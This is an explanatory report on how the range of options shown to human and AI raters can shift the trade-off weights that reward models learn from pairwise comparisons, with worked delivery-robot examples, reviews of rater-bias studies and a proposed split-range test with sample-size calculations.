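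Finally, the developer trains the AI system to produce outputs that score highly. With language models, the developer usually also subtracts a penalty from the score for moving too far from the original model. According to Lambert, the developers of InstructGPT, an early chatbot trained this way, used 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 to train the chatbot against it. The reward model has to score many outputs that no rater has compared, so an exchange rate learned from the query set also affects situations outside that set.

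Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the language model to fit the comparisons. A range effect in the raters' choices would still affect the language model, because those choices are still the only source of the trade-offs.

### Explicit weights in robotics, implied ones in language

In robotics, the reward is often a weighted sum of measured attributes, such as speed and distance from other cars. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) fits rewards of this kind for pandemic restrictions, insulin doses and highway driving. The developer can divide one weight by another to get the exchange rate between the two attributes.

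Other robotics researchers use neural networks, which have no single weight for each attribute. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, train networks to score simulated robots' movements. They explain that earlier methods for choosing informative queries often used simple models, such as linear ones, because the methods had to sample many possible versions of the reward, which takes a lot of computation with a large network.

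A language reward model usually consists of a language model with a small extra layer that turns its final internal state into one number, the score. These scores imply an exchange rate between qualities such as accuracy and brevity, even though nothing inside the model is labelled with either name. If removing one factual error raises a response's score as much as cutting 60 words, the implied rate is 60 words per error. The rate may be different for another response or prompt.

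The raters' trade-off weights are also implicit. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes how 16 annotators compared pairs of research reports. Their guidelines covered four aspects of quality but deliberately set no fixed weights, partly so that the choices would capture how people trade these aspects off. Those trade-offs could also depend on how much the reports varied on each aspect.

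Some newer reward models write a critique of two responses and then name the better one, instead of giving scores. Training on raters' choices should push these models towards the raters' exchange rates too, although no simple formula describes the result. The models' critiques are not a reliable guide to those rates. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, found that 20% to 30% of the correct choices by leading models came with flawed critiques.

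### How the range effect passes through the fit

Suppose a delivery robot's trips differ only in the number of hard brakings, H, and the minutes of delay, D. When the range of delays is R₀, a rater gives each hard braking a weight of b_H and each minute a weight of b_D. The rater's exchange rate is b_H/b_D, the minutes of delay they would accept to avoid one hard braking.

Now suppose the range of delays changes to R and the weight on each minute is multiplied by (R/R₀)^−g. A positive g means relative thinking, a negative g means focusing, and a g of 0 means a constant exchange rate. The difference between the rater's scores for trips A and B is then

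r_A − r_B = b_H(H_B − H_A) + b_D(R/R₀)^−g × (D_B − D_A)

This has exactly the form that the developer assumes when fitting a linear reward with the Bradley–Terry formula. With enough varied comparisons, the fitted weights will therefore be w_H = b_H and w_D = b_D(R/R₀)^−g. The weight on delay changes by the same factor as the rater's, and the fitted exchange rate is

w_H/w_D = (b_H/b_D) × (R/R₀)^g

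Collecting more comparisons of the same kind does not remove a range effect. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that if raters' choice probabilities fit the Bradley–Terry formula, a sufficiently flexible model fitted to unlimited data will reproduce those probabilities. But the probabilities are specific to the query set the raters saw, so if its range affected them, extra data only makes the estimate of the affected weight more precise.

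A range effect breaks an assumption of the Bradley–Terry model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the assumption that the probability of a preference depends only on the difference in rewards. With a range effect, it also depends on the other trips in the query set. However, the formula can still fit the comparisons perfectly if they all come from a single range.

If the range of hard brakings changes too, the weight on hard brakings changes in the same way, and the exchange rate changes only if the two weights change by different factors. For example, if both ranges quadruple and g is 0.5 for both attributes, both weights halve and the exchange rate stays the same.

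Halving all the weights also makes the raters look less consistent, because it shrinks every score difference. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) notes that rescaling a reward has the same effect on predicted choices as changing how random they are. Halving the rewards could still affect a language model's training. If the penalty for moving away from the original model stays the same, halving all the rewards has the same effect as keeping them and doubling the penalty.

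### A delivery robot

Suppose raters compare trips with delays of 0 to 10 minutes and accept 3 extra minutes to avoid one hard braking. If the company then shows them delays of 0 to 40 minutes without changing the range of hard brakings, the fitted exchange rate becomes 3 × 4^g minutes per hard braking. The table also includes g = 0.34, which matches Somerville's estimate from shopping decisions.

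| g | Type of rater | Minutes per hard braking | Time saving needed to justify two hard brakings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Judges only by position in the range | 12 | 24 minutes |
| 0.5 | Relative thinker | 6 | 12 minutes |
| 0.34 | Relative thinker, as in Somerville's estimate | 4.8 | 9.6 minutes |
| 0 | Constant exchange rate | 3 | 6 minutes |
| −0.5 | Focuser | 1.5 | 3 minutes |

Suppose the robot can save 8 minutes by taking a route with two more hard brakings. At a rate of 3, the two hard brakings count as much as 6 minutes, so the robot takes the faster route. At a rate of 6, they count as much as 12 minutes, so it doesn't. Any g above about 0.21 changes this decision. Focusing causes the opposite error. At a rate of 1.5, the robot would accept two more hard brakings to save 4 minutes, which it would not do at a rate of 3.

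Training can turn a modest change in raters' choices into a complete change in a robot's behaviour. Suppose each hard braking has a weight of 0.6, and each minute saved has a weight of 0.2 with the narrow range and 0.1 with the wide one. The faster route then leads by 0.4 points with the narrow range (8 × 0.2 − 2 × 0.6) and trails by 0.4 points with the wide one. Raters would choose it 60% of the time with the narrow range and 40% with the wide one. A robot that always takes the higher-scoring route would go from always choosing the faster route to never choosing it.

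The penalty that developers use with language models only partly softens this. If the original system picks each route half the time and the penalty has a strength of λ, the ideal trained system picks the faster route with probability 1/(1 + e^(−lead/λ)). With λ = 0.1, this probability is 98% after training on the narrow range and 2% after training on the wide one.

None of this shows that 3 minutes is the right rate. The calculation simply started with the 0-to-10-minute range, and a company that started with the wide range would have treated 6 minutes as normal. The comparisons alone do not show which rate, if either, people would endorse after thinking it over.

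The exchange rate can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to the range. Most methods score a trajectory by adding up the reward at each step, which assumes that raters judge only what happened during the recording. Knox and colleagues give the example of two cars near a brick wall. One escapes a crash with a scrape, while the other is speeding towards the wall but has not hit it when the recording ends. Adding up the rewards favours the second car, because only the first touched the wall. In a simulated grid world, Knox and colleagues predicted people's choices better by assuming that people judged how far each trajectory fell short of the best possible decisions. A delivery robot's raters might likewise approve of hard braking that avoids a collision.

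### Which range counts?

The delivery example assumes that raters respond to the range of delays in the whole query set. If they respond only to the two trips they are comparing, each attribute's range is the difference between those trips on that attribute.

Relative thinking then cannot reverse a choice that involves only two attributes, because the larger gain still counts for more, but it can reverse one that involves three. Suppose one trip is better by 5 units of utility on delay, and the other is better by 2 on hard braking and 2 on noise. The first trip is better overall, by 5 to 4. But if the multiplier is the range to the power −0.5, the gain of 5 counts as 5 × 5^−0.5, or 2.24, and each gain of 2 counts as 1.41, so the second trip wins by 2.83 to 2.24. A focuser makes the opposite mistake. With g = −0.5, the multiplier is the range to the power 0.5, and a single gain of 5 beats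 two gains of 3, even though the two are worth 6 together.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues limit comparisons to pairs that differ in at most two features because they expect these to be easier to judge. This would also prevent relative thinking from reversing a choice within a pair. Developers cannot easily do the same with chatbot responses, which usually differ in many ways.

Even with two attributes, the query set can change the fitted exchange rate when raters respond only to the pair in front of them. This is because the fit uses how often raters choose an option, not just which option most of them choose. Suppose one hard braking is worth 3 minutes, and every pair offers a time saving at the cost of three hard brakings, which are worth 9 minutes. With g = 0.5, the faster trip's lead is the square root of the minutes saved, minus 3:

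| Minutes saved in the pairs | Faster trip's lead | Fitted break-even saving | Fitted minutes per hard braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or 16 | −1 or +1 | 10 minutes | 3.3 |
| 1 or 25 | −2 or +2 | 13 minutes | 4.3 |

Most raters choose correctly in all four pairs, because they accept savings of more than 9 minutes and refuse smaller ones. But a linear reward must put the break-even point halfway between the two savings, and this halfway point rises when the savings vary more. After training on the second query set, the robot would refuse three hard brakings to save 12 minutes, although most raters would accept them. Curved values can cause a similar error even without a range effect.

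In this example, a linear reward can match the raters' choice probabilities exactly because there are only two kinds of pairs. With more kinds, it usually cannot match them all. Pukdee and colleagues show that the fitted reward then matches the probabilities as closely as possible on average, with each pair counted in proportion to how often raters compare it. The exchange rate can therefore depend on the mix of pairs as well as on the range.

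*Pairwise Attribute Normalization* cites some evidence, from Noguchi and Stewart, that people repeatedly compare options two at a time on one attribute. But the paper's own model, which also produces magnitude effects, would allow reversals even with two attributes.

Raters could also learn a range over a session, as people did in Walasek and Stewart's experiments with gambles. They might then judge each delay against the delays they expect. Expectations had a similar effect when Bushong and colleagues asked people about saving $5 on a phone.

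If the range builds up over a session, its effect should grow as raters see more pairs. With g = 0.5, a rater who has seen delays of only 0 to 20 minutes would have an exchange rate of 4.2, compared with 6 after seeing the full range. The reward model would blend the early and late rates.

Past experience may limit the effect. Most people have waited for deliveries, so they may judge a delay against the ones they remember, whatever the query set contains. The exchange rate would then stay at 3 with both query sets, although raters used to different delivery times might disagree. Past experience helps less with unfamiliar measurements, such as how abruptly a robot's acceleration changes.

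### What sets the ranges in practice?

Developers can set the ranges without meaning to, because the ranges depend on which outputs they collect and how they choose pairs from them.

If both responses come from the same language model, they may be similar in length and quality. A larger mix of models usually gives a wider range. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) used 30 models from 12 families to generate responses to each prompt. To make the responses more varied, it also instructed each model to follow a randomly chosen principle of helpfulness, truthfulness or honesty. A large language model compared the responses, but a developer could show the same responses to people.

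The rule for choosing pairs matters as well. Melikidze and colleagues tested several rules, including choosing two responses at random, choosing the best and the worst, and choosing pairs with a large predicted gap in quality. Rules of the last kind matched or beat earlier methods with as little as one-sixth of the data, so developers have a good reason to use them. But they could also widen the ranges that raters see, especially for attributes closely tied to quality.

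Another rule in the same study pairs a response from a very small model with one from a much larger model and assumes that the larger model's response is better. No rater compares the two, so a rater's range effect cannot enter. The exchange rates depend instead on how the two models' responses differ.

#### Active query selection

Developers often use active learning, in which an algorithm chooses the comparisons that should be most informative. Liu and colleagues treat this as experimental design, where the goal is to train the most accurate reward model possible from a limited number of comparisons. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) describes the original approach, which trains several reward models and picks the pairs on which they disagree most. Zhou and Biyik instead pick the pair whose answer should reveal the most about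 the reward model's parameters.

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) favours pairs with nearly equal predicted rewards, because choices between them are the hardest to predict. The ranges can still be wide, since two options can be nearly equal overall while differing greatly on each attribute. If one hard braking is worth 3 minutes of delay, a trip with 12 fewer minutes of delay and four more hard brakings ties with the trip it is compared to, and so does a trip with 3 fewer minutes and one more hard braking. The first pair reveals more about the exchange rate, because a small error in the rate changes the predicted choice more. An algorithm that selects pairs to estimate the weights precisely may therefore favour large differences.

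Active learning can also change the ranges as the estimates change. Suppose the company chooses near-ties, so the range of delays grows in proportion to the estimated exchange rate, from 10 minutes wide at an estimate of 3 to 20 minutes wide at an estimate of 6. Suppose also that g is 0.5 and raters respond only to the latest batch. If the first batch has delays of 0 to 40 minutes, the first estimate is 6, and the next three batches lower it to 4.2, 3.6 and 3.3.

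In this case, active learning gradually removes the effect of the first range. But the estimate settles at 3 only because of how the company scaled the range. If the company made the range twice as wide at every exchange rate, the estimate would settle at 6.

Algorithms can also choose which prompts to use. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) reports an experiment in which a language model generated two responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and an algorithm then selected 175 of these pairs for training. Selecting prompts this way could change the ranges even if the model and its responses stay the same, because responses vary more for some prompts than for others.

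#### Scenarios that designers make up

Designers who invent the scenarios can set the ranges directly. In the method of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, a language model proposes the reward features and estimates the lowest and highest total each is likely to reach. The algorithm then creates imaginary trajectories by drawing values uniformly between those limits, and chooses the pair it is most uncertain about.

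If a language model guessed that deliveries could be up to 40 minutes late instead of 10, the reward learned from people with g = 0.5 would have twice the exchange rate. The imagined trips could be impossible. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge that many of their trajectories may be physically implausible, and leave open whether people could judge them meaningfully. Their experiments used preferences from known reward functions or a language model, so they do not show how people would respond to the guessed ranges.

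The length of each recording matters too, because longer recordings leave more time for delays and hard brakings to add up, so both ranges tend to widen. If they widen by the same proportion and g is the same for both attributes, the exchange rate does not change. But if delays build up steadily while hard brakings are rare, the two ranges may widen by different proportions.

#### Outputs that change between training rounds

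Many developers collect comparisons more than once. According to Lambert, training for leading models such as ChatGPT and Claude involved many rounds by 2026. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that training a system against a reward can change the distribution of later comparisons, because the trained system produces different outputs.

Developers sometimes retrain their models to keep up with such changes. Wang and colleagues score their reward model's critiques with a second model, which they keep retraining because the critiques change during training. Melikidze and colleagues retrain their reward model after each batch of comparisons. Retraining helps a model score new kinds of outputs, but it can also change the exchange rates if those outputs have different ranges.

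Suppose the delivery robot's first version has delays of 0 to 40 minutes, and comparisons from relative thinkers with g = 0.5 give an exchange rate of 6. Training makes the robot more punctual, so the next round has delays of only 0 to 10 minutes, and the rate falls to 3. The company might wrongly conclude that people have become more impatient, when only the robot's delays have changed. If the raters were focusers with g = −0.5, the rate would rise from 1.5 to 3. A linear reward fitted to both rounds together would usually have a rate between the two rounds' rates, depending partly on how many comparisons came from each.

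## What do studies of human and AI feedback show so far?

Nobody seems to have directly tested whether showing raters a different range of options changes the trade-off weights a reward model learns from their choices. Such a test would randomly assign raters to see a narrow or a wide range, then compare the weights fitted to each group's choices. Searches of preprints for range effects, context effects and the distribution of queries or scenarios found no such study with human raters, although one may exist in a journal those searches did not cover.

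*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports two experiments on a closely related question. Researchers randomly assigned people to different training or question wording, which changed both their preferences and the rewards learned from them. Developers can therefore shift a reward by changing how they ask for preferences, but neither experiment varied the range of the options.

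*CRED* (2026) varied the set of queries. Twenty-five people compared pairs of robot trajectories that different algorithms had generated, and the learned rewards differed in accuracy. But the algorithms' pairs also differed in ways other than range, such as how easy people found them to judge.

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that the mix of pairs can by itself change the fitted weights when the Bradley–Terry formula cannot match raters' choices exactly. Even a clean difference in weights between two query sets would therefore not prove that raters had reacted to the range of options.

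### The same choice on ten occasions

Psychologists call a preference constructed when a person works it out while answering instead of recalling one they already had. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) suggests that annotators may construct preferences, particularly when a task is ambiguous or involves values. Range effects are more likely if annotators decide what counts as a long delay only after seeing some delays, but evidence of constructed preferences does not measure these effects.

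*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) examined how often people contradict themselves when choosing which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, and people could complete ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their features shuffled.

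In the larger of two studies by Boerstler and colleagues, people chose between patients who differed in years of life gained, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, ability to work afterwards and obesity. The results cover the 52 people who answered at least 300 questions. On three pairs chosen to be easy, people made their usual choice at least 99% of the time. On three pairs chosen to be controversial, 12% to 14% of answers went against the person's usual choice. Boerstler and colleagues report a range of 10% to 18% for controversial pairs across both studies.

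This much inconsistency is compatible with the Bradley–Terry model, in which people choose less consistently when two options have similar scores. In the model, someone who picks the same patient 86% of the time scores that patient about 1.8 points higher than the other. People did choose less consistently when their own fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session, then compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. The table shows how often two models predicted the same choice.

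| Models compared | Smaller study | Larger study |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, different sessions | 81% | 80% |
| Different people | 75% | 73% |
| Simulated person who always follows one rule | 88% | 89% |

People seem to agree with themselves only slightly more than with strangers, but the comparison is uneven because the models of single sessions had more random error. They used only about 60 choices each, while the models of different people used all of each person's sessions. Even the simulated person, who never wavers, reached only 89% agreement. Real people scored 7 to 9 points lower, either because their weights changed or because they wavered between similar patients.

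The study shows how much fitted models can differ from day to day when the range of options stays fixed. It cannot show a range effect because every session used the same possible values. Years of life gained, for example, were always 0, 5, 10, 20 or 25. Unlike a range effect, random variation in choices largely averages out over many comparisons.

### Raters who defend the wrong answer

In choice blindness experiments, the experimenter secretly swaps what people chose for something they rejected, and many people then explain why they chose it. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested this with 50 people, who each compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses and justified half of their choices on a page that showed only one response. For four pairs, that page showed the response they had rejected and labelled it as their choice.

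People objected in only 9% of the 200 swaps, in which they received the response they had not chosen, and 39 of the 50 people never objected. One person chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then received the other response, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet. The person praised it as "specific and accurate".

Raters with firm reasons for a choice should find the opposite choice hard to defend, so the result suggests that many of these preferences were weak. But people could not see both responses while writing, and Wu counted a swap as detected only if they explicitly objected. Nine people who never objected described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards, so some of the 91% of swaps counted as undetected had been noticed.

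The swaps came after people had chosen, so they could not have affected which response people preferred. Wu also did not show different people different ranges of options. The more relevant result is people's 56% agreement with the dataset's existing labels, only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. If people liked the two responses in many pairs almost equally, a small change in the weight on one attribute could have reversed their choices.

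Wu also trained reward models on a large dataset with some of the labels reversed. Reversing 10% of the labels at random lowered the smaller model's accuracy on new pairs by only 0.9 percentage points. Reversing 30% did far more damage when the labels came from the closest pairs than from the clearest ones. Range effects should change close choices most, although they would reverse only some of them.

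### Language models that learn relative values

Developers also use language models as raters, and these could show range effects too. The earliest relevant evidence comes from *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models* (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, 2024), which used a gambling game adapted from research on people. Eight slot machines came in four fixed pairs, with average payoffs of $15 and $18, $21 and $24, $27 and $30, and $33 and $36. A language model played each pair five times, seeing both payoffs, and then chose between every possible pair of machines.

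GPT-4 Turbo tended to choose a machine that had been the better of its original pair over one that paid $3 more but had been the worse of its own pair. For example, it might choose the $18 machine over the $21 one. When the prompt stated how much more one machine had paid than the other, Llama 2 usually chose the $18 machine even over the $33 one. The bias disappeared when the models were prompted to estimate each machine's payoff before choosing.

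The same researchers then tested four models on five such games in *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (2024). They described the value a model gives a payoff as

value = (1 − ω) × A + ω × P

A is the payoff's position in the range of all payoffs so far, and P is its position in the range of payoffs in that round. If ω is 0, only the size of the payoff matters. The average estimate of ω was 0.13 with neutral prompts and 0.26 with prompts that spelled out the differences.

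Even these small values of ω can reverse a choice. Ignoring random variation, the $18 machine has an A of 3/21 and a P of 1, while the $21 machine has an A of 6/21 and a P of 0. With an ω of 0.13, their values are almost equal, at about 0.25. With an ω of 0.26, the $18 machine has a value of 0.37 and the $21 machine has a value of 0.21.

This resembles relative thinking, but money was the only attribute in the games, so there was no exchange rate between attributes to measure. The models are also much older than today's leading ones. Hayes and colleagues also found the bias in a model trained only to predict text, so it may not come only from human feedback.

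### Newer tests of AI raters

*Semantic Bandits* (2026) found that language models tried more options when rewards were negative numbers than when they were equivalent positive ones. The paper attributes this to expectations about scales that the models learned from text. The experiments had few repetitions, but the result suggests that AI raters may bring their own ranges to a task, as Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt thought people did.

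In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had language models choose between hotel rooms on behalf of a user. They then used a logit model to estimate willingness to pay, which is the exchange rate between money and a room's features. Rooms cost from HK$1,600 to HK$3,200 a night. When Gemini 3.1 Pro had no information about the user, its choices implied that access to the hotel's club was worth HK$849.

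When the prompt included three past choices where the user had picked the more expensive room, that value rose tenfold, to about HK$8,500. It rose 8.5-fold for GPT-4o and 6.4-fold for Llama 3.3. These examples were good evidence that the user cared little about money, so this is not a range effect. The size of the increase may also be misleading, because willingness to pay becomes enormous when a model gives price almost no weight.

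Wording also had a large effect. The club's description was longer than those of the other attributes, and shortening it cut Llama 3.3's value for club access from HK$1,874 to HK$864. Two sets of responses with identical ranges could therefore produce different exchange rates if they describe an attribute at different lengths.

Earlier scores also affect the scores AI judges give. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models score the same 20 texts from 0 to 5. When the prompt presented a text as a revision and included a random earlier score below 4, seven of the models gave lower scores. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's scores fell by 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41.

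In the models Kapetanovic and colleagues examined more closely, the exact value of the low earlier score made little difference. The judges may therefore have been reacting to being told that an earlier version had done poorly, rather than anchoring on the number. Either way, lowering every response's score by the same amount would not change an exchange rate.

The order of the responses can matter even more. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), Awuni, Achenie and colleagues found that judges from four families of open models reversed 55% of their verdicts when the two responses switched places. Random verdicts would reverse only half the time, so the judges must often have favoured a position. The purpose of a task matters too. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), five models' rankings of countries changed with what the models were writing, such as a Reddit post or a news article.

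*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) is a preregistered test of whether an AI model's choices depend on which other options are available, a question closer to range effects.

AI raters often give the same answer every time, which is another problem for estimating exchange rates. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models with people on kidney choices. About 17% of human answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6% for the eight models included in this measure. Part of the gap comes from disagreement between different people, which repeated answers from one model cannot show.

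For example, suppose an AI rater always accepts three hard brakings to save 16 minutes and always refuses them to save 4 minutes. Its exchange rate could be between 1.3 and 5.3 minutes per hard braking, so a range effect could double the rate from 2 to 4 without changing either answer.

### Weights that differ between judges and datasets

The largest study of AI judges' weights is *JudgeProfile* (2026), by Cao, Liu and colleagues. They had 21 language models judge 50,013 pairs of responses from 17 datasets. Each judge picked the better response and also compared the two on 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and detail. They then used a logistic model to estimate how much each attribute influenced the judge's overall choices.

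When two judges picked different winners, they still agreed on 86% of the attribute comparisons. They differed more in how they weighted the attributes. Weights fitted to different halves of one judge's data were very similar, but the average correlation between two judges' weights was 0.61. For example, Gemma 4 31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, while Gemma 3 27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness.

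The range probably explains little of the difference between judges, because they all saw the same pairs. It could explain some of that difference only if the judges responded differently to the same ranges, as relative thinkers and focusers would.

The datasets also differed in which attributes went with the preferred response. More verbose responses tended to win in Nectar and lose in PPE Best-of-K. These results come from each dataset's own labels, so they don't show that one judge's weights changed between datasets.

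A range effect alone could not reverse the effect of verbosity. In both relative thinking and focusing, a wider range makes an attribute matter more or less, but never turns an advantage into a disadvantage. The reversal could have several other causes:

- **Different standards:** Some datasets use people's or AI models' preferences as labels, while others use benchmark criteria such as a correct final answer.
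- **Curved values:** More detail may improve short responses but make long ones tedious.
- **Related attributes:** Longer responses may be more accurate in one dataset and more repetitive in another.

Differences in the size of a weight are also hard to interpret, because the judges apparently compared only which response had more of an attribute, not how much more. Suppose raters in two datasets take off 0.1 points for every 100 extra words. If the longer response typically has 100 extra words in the first dataset and 400 in the second, the weight on "longer" would be about −0.1 in the first and −0.4 in the second, even though the raters' exchange rate is the same. Like a normalised weight, this kind of weight should grow as the differences between responses grow.

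Cao and colleagues also fitted new weights to each dataset's labels, which raised the judges' average agreement with those labels from 66% to 72%. But if a range effect had influenced the labels, the new weights would reproduce it.

### How similar are the experiments to annotation work?

#### Numbers or impressions

Participants in most range experiments read exact numbers, such as a rent or a commute time, but AI raters usually have to judge accuracy or helpfulness from the response itself. Yeung and Soman found that wide ranges shifted preferences towards the option that was better on the attribute that was easier to judge. If the same happens with AI feedback, wide ranges could make raters care more about length or formatting and less about accuracy.

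Accuracy seems hard to judge. When AI judges in *JudgeProfile* picked different winners, they agreed on which response was more factually accurate only 64% of the time, compared with 92% for harmfulness. Raters may also miss some differences. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that comparisons alone cannot separate what raters value from what they notice.

People can still judge options relative to one another when they learn the options' values from experience. Hayes and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants learned the payoffs of several options by choosing between them in pairs. Participants then preferred one option to another that paid $15 more on average, because the first had been the better option in its original pair.

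#### Two attributes or many

Many of the experiments used options with only two attributes, while chatbot responses differ in dozens of ways. Having more attributes may favour focusing, as in the contract experiments by Bondi and colleagues, although the peatland survey suggested the opposite. With more than two attributes, a range effect can also reverse a choice within a single pair.

#### One question or hundreds

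People in the contract experiments ranked a single set of options, while an AI rater may compare hundreds of pairs from one source. This suggests that the range effect is larger in annotation work, and that it develops gradually, in a way Baron's paired comparisons could not detect.

Other things besides raters' sense of the range can change during a long session. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes that psychological strain leads raters to prefer warmer, more validating responses. The paper did not test this on raters, but such a shift could be mistaken for an effect of learning the range of options.

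#### Time pressure

People who rate AI outputs may work quickly, especially if their pay depends on how many comparisons they finish. In the larger kidney study, the median time for a repeated choice was 6 seconds, even though each patient had five features. Haste does not seem to explain participants' inconsistency, because on the controversial pairs they took longer when they went against their usual choice.

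Time pressure could still affect how people respond to the range, although the contract experiments and Walasek and Stewart's rapid gambles suggest opposite effects.

#### Whose preferences count

Unlike apartment hunters and shoppers, who judge what they would like, raters of AI responses often judge what would be good for someone else. They may have no personal standard for how much detail a stranger's medical answer needs, which would make them rely more on the other responses they have seen. Clear guidelines could reduce this reliance by giving raters a fixed standard, such as that any invented fact is worse than any amount of unnecessary length.

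## How could developers detect a range effect?

Developers usually test a reward model on held-out pairs, which are comparisons they set aside before fitting it. This test shows how well the model predicts choices, but it can't reveal a range effect if the held-out pairs come from the same query set as the training pairs.

Suppose the delivery robot's raters accept 3 minutes of delay to avoid one hard braking when delays range from 0 to 10 minutes, but 6 minutes when delays range from 0 to 40. If the company shows them only the wider range, its reward model learns a rate of 6 minutes per hard braking. Raters used the same rate on the held-out pairs because they saw the wider range there too, so the model predicts their choices as well as any model could.

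A model with a rate of 3 would do worse on this test because it would predict that most raters accept two more hard brakings to save 8 minutes, when most refuse. A company that picks the most accurate model would therefore pick the one with the range effect.

Training more models on the same choices would not help either. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compares 25 reward models that were about equally accurate on familiar data but disagreed on unfamiliar data. Developers can use such disagreement to spot questions that the data didn't settle. But a range effect would not make the models disagree, because they would all learn the same trade-off rate from the same raters.

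### The split-range test

A company can find out whether the range matters by showing different ranges to different raters:

1. Choose several target pairs that fit inside the narrow range. In one, for example, the first trip might be 6 minutes faster but have two more hard brakings.
2. Build two sets of surrounding pairs, one with delays of 0 to 10 minutes and the other with delays of 0 to 40. Keep everything else the same, including the range of hard brakings, the number of pairs and the instructions.
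3. Randomly assign each rater to one set, and mix the same target pairs into both without marking them.
4. Compare how often the two groups choose the faster trip in each target pair.
5. Fit a reward to each group's choices and compare the exchange rates.

The target pairs should be close calls, because a small change in a weight rarely affects an obvious choice. For this reason, Bondi and colleagues first tested their work contracts on 300 people. They planned to try other contracts if the share preferring the contract with less work fell outside 42% to 58%, but it was 48.5%.

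Both groups have to see identical pairs, not just similar levels of one attribute. In the peatland survey, the competing programmes' prices differed between the groups, so the two groups could have accepted the same price at different rates even if people's preferences were fixed.

Developers can also put some target pairs at the start of the session and others near the end. The groups should give similar answers before they have seen much of either range. If their answers differ only later, raters probably learned the range during the session.

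If fewer raters choose the faster trip after seeing the wide range, that suggests relative thinking, while an increase suggests focusing. By the reasoning Bondi and colleagues apply to their own groups, a gap of 10 percentage points means the range would change the choice of at least 10% of raters. The true share could be higher because opposite shifts by relative thinkers and focusers partly cancel out. Showing both ranges to every rater could reveal whose choices change, but the first range might affect how raters respond to the second.

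The last step should include two fits for each group, one using only the target pairs and one using all the group's pairs, as the company would in practice. The target pairs need to offer varied trade-offs, such as two hard brakings against 4, 6 or 8 minutes. If the exchange rates differ between groups in both fits, the surrounding pairs changed how raters judged the trips. If they differ only in the fit that uses all the pairs, the raters' judgments may not have changed.

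A difference on the target pairs could still come from the size of the delays rather than their range, because the longest delay rises from 10 minutes to 40. To rule this out, the company could compare delays of 30 to 40 minutes with delays of 0 to 40, using target pairs with delays between 30 and 40. This keeps the longest delay the same but changes the average. A second comparison, of 15 to 25 minutes with 0 to 40, would keep the average the same but change the longest delay. A range effect should appear in both comparisons.

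The test is harder to run on chatbot responses, because developers can't set a response's accuracy or tone as precisely as they can set a delay. A company could select pairs of responses from a large pool so that one group of people sees small differences in length and the other sees large ones. But if longer responses also tend to be more accurate, the range of accuracy will widen too, and the test will show only the combined effect of both ranges.

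### How many raters does the test need?

Researchers usually plan for 80% power and a 5% significance level. Gan (2025), in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*, explains that these settings give a study an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size if it exists, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no effect.

Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of the two groups that choose the faster trip in a target pair. The number of raters needed in each group is about

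n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. *Multidisciplinary perspectives on pediatric nurse prescribing* used this formula to plan a survey comparing nurses with physicians. For shares of 50% and 40%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 raters per group.

The table also shows what each change in choices would mean for the exchange rate. It assumes that the faster trip saves 6 minutes but has two more hard brakings, each with a weight of 0.6. With the narrow range, each minute has a weight of 0.2, so the two trips tie.

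| Choose the faster trip, narrow range | Choose the faster trip, wide range | Change in minutes per hard braking | Raters per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35% | 3 to 6.2 | 167 |
| 50% | 40% | 3 to 4.5 | 385 |
| 50% | 45% | 3 to 3.6 | About 1,560 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of raters needed. *Statistical primer*, a guide to these calculations, uses a slightly different formula that gives 388 and about 1,565 for the last two rows. If raters were less consistent than the table assumes, the same change in the exchange rate would change fewer choices, so the company would need more raters.

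With 385 raters per group, the company would probably detect relative thinking as strong as in Somerville's shopping experiment, which would raise the exchange rate from 3 to 4.8. But finding no significant difference would not prove that the range has no effect. If exactly half of each group chose the faster trip, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −7 to +7 percentage points, so the wide range could have raised the exchange rate to about 3.9. Gan recommends reporting confidence intervals because a significance test alone does not show how large an effect might be.

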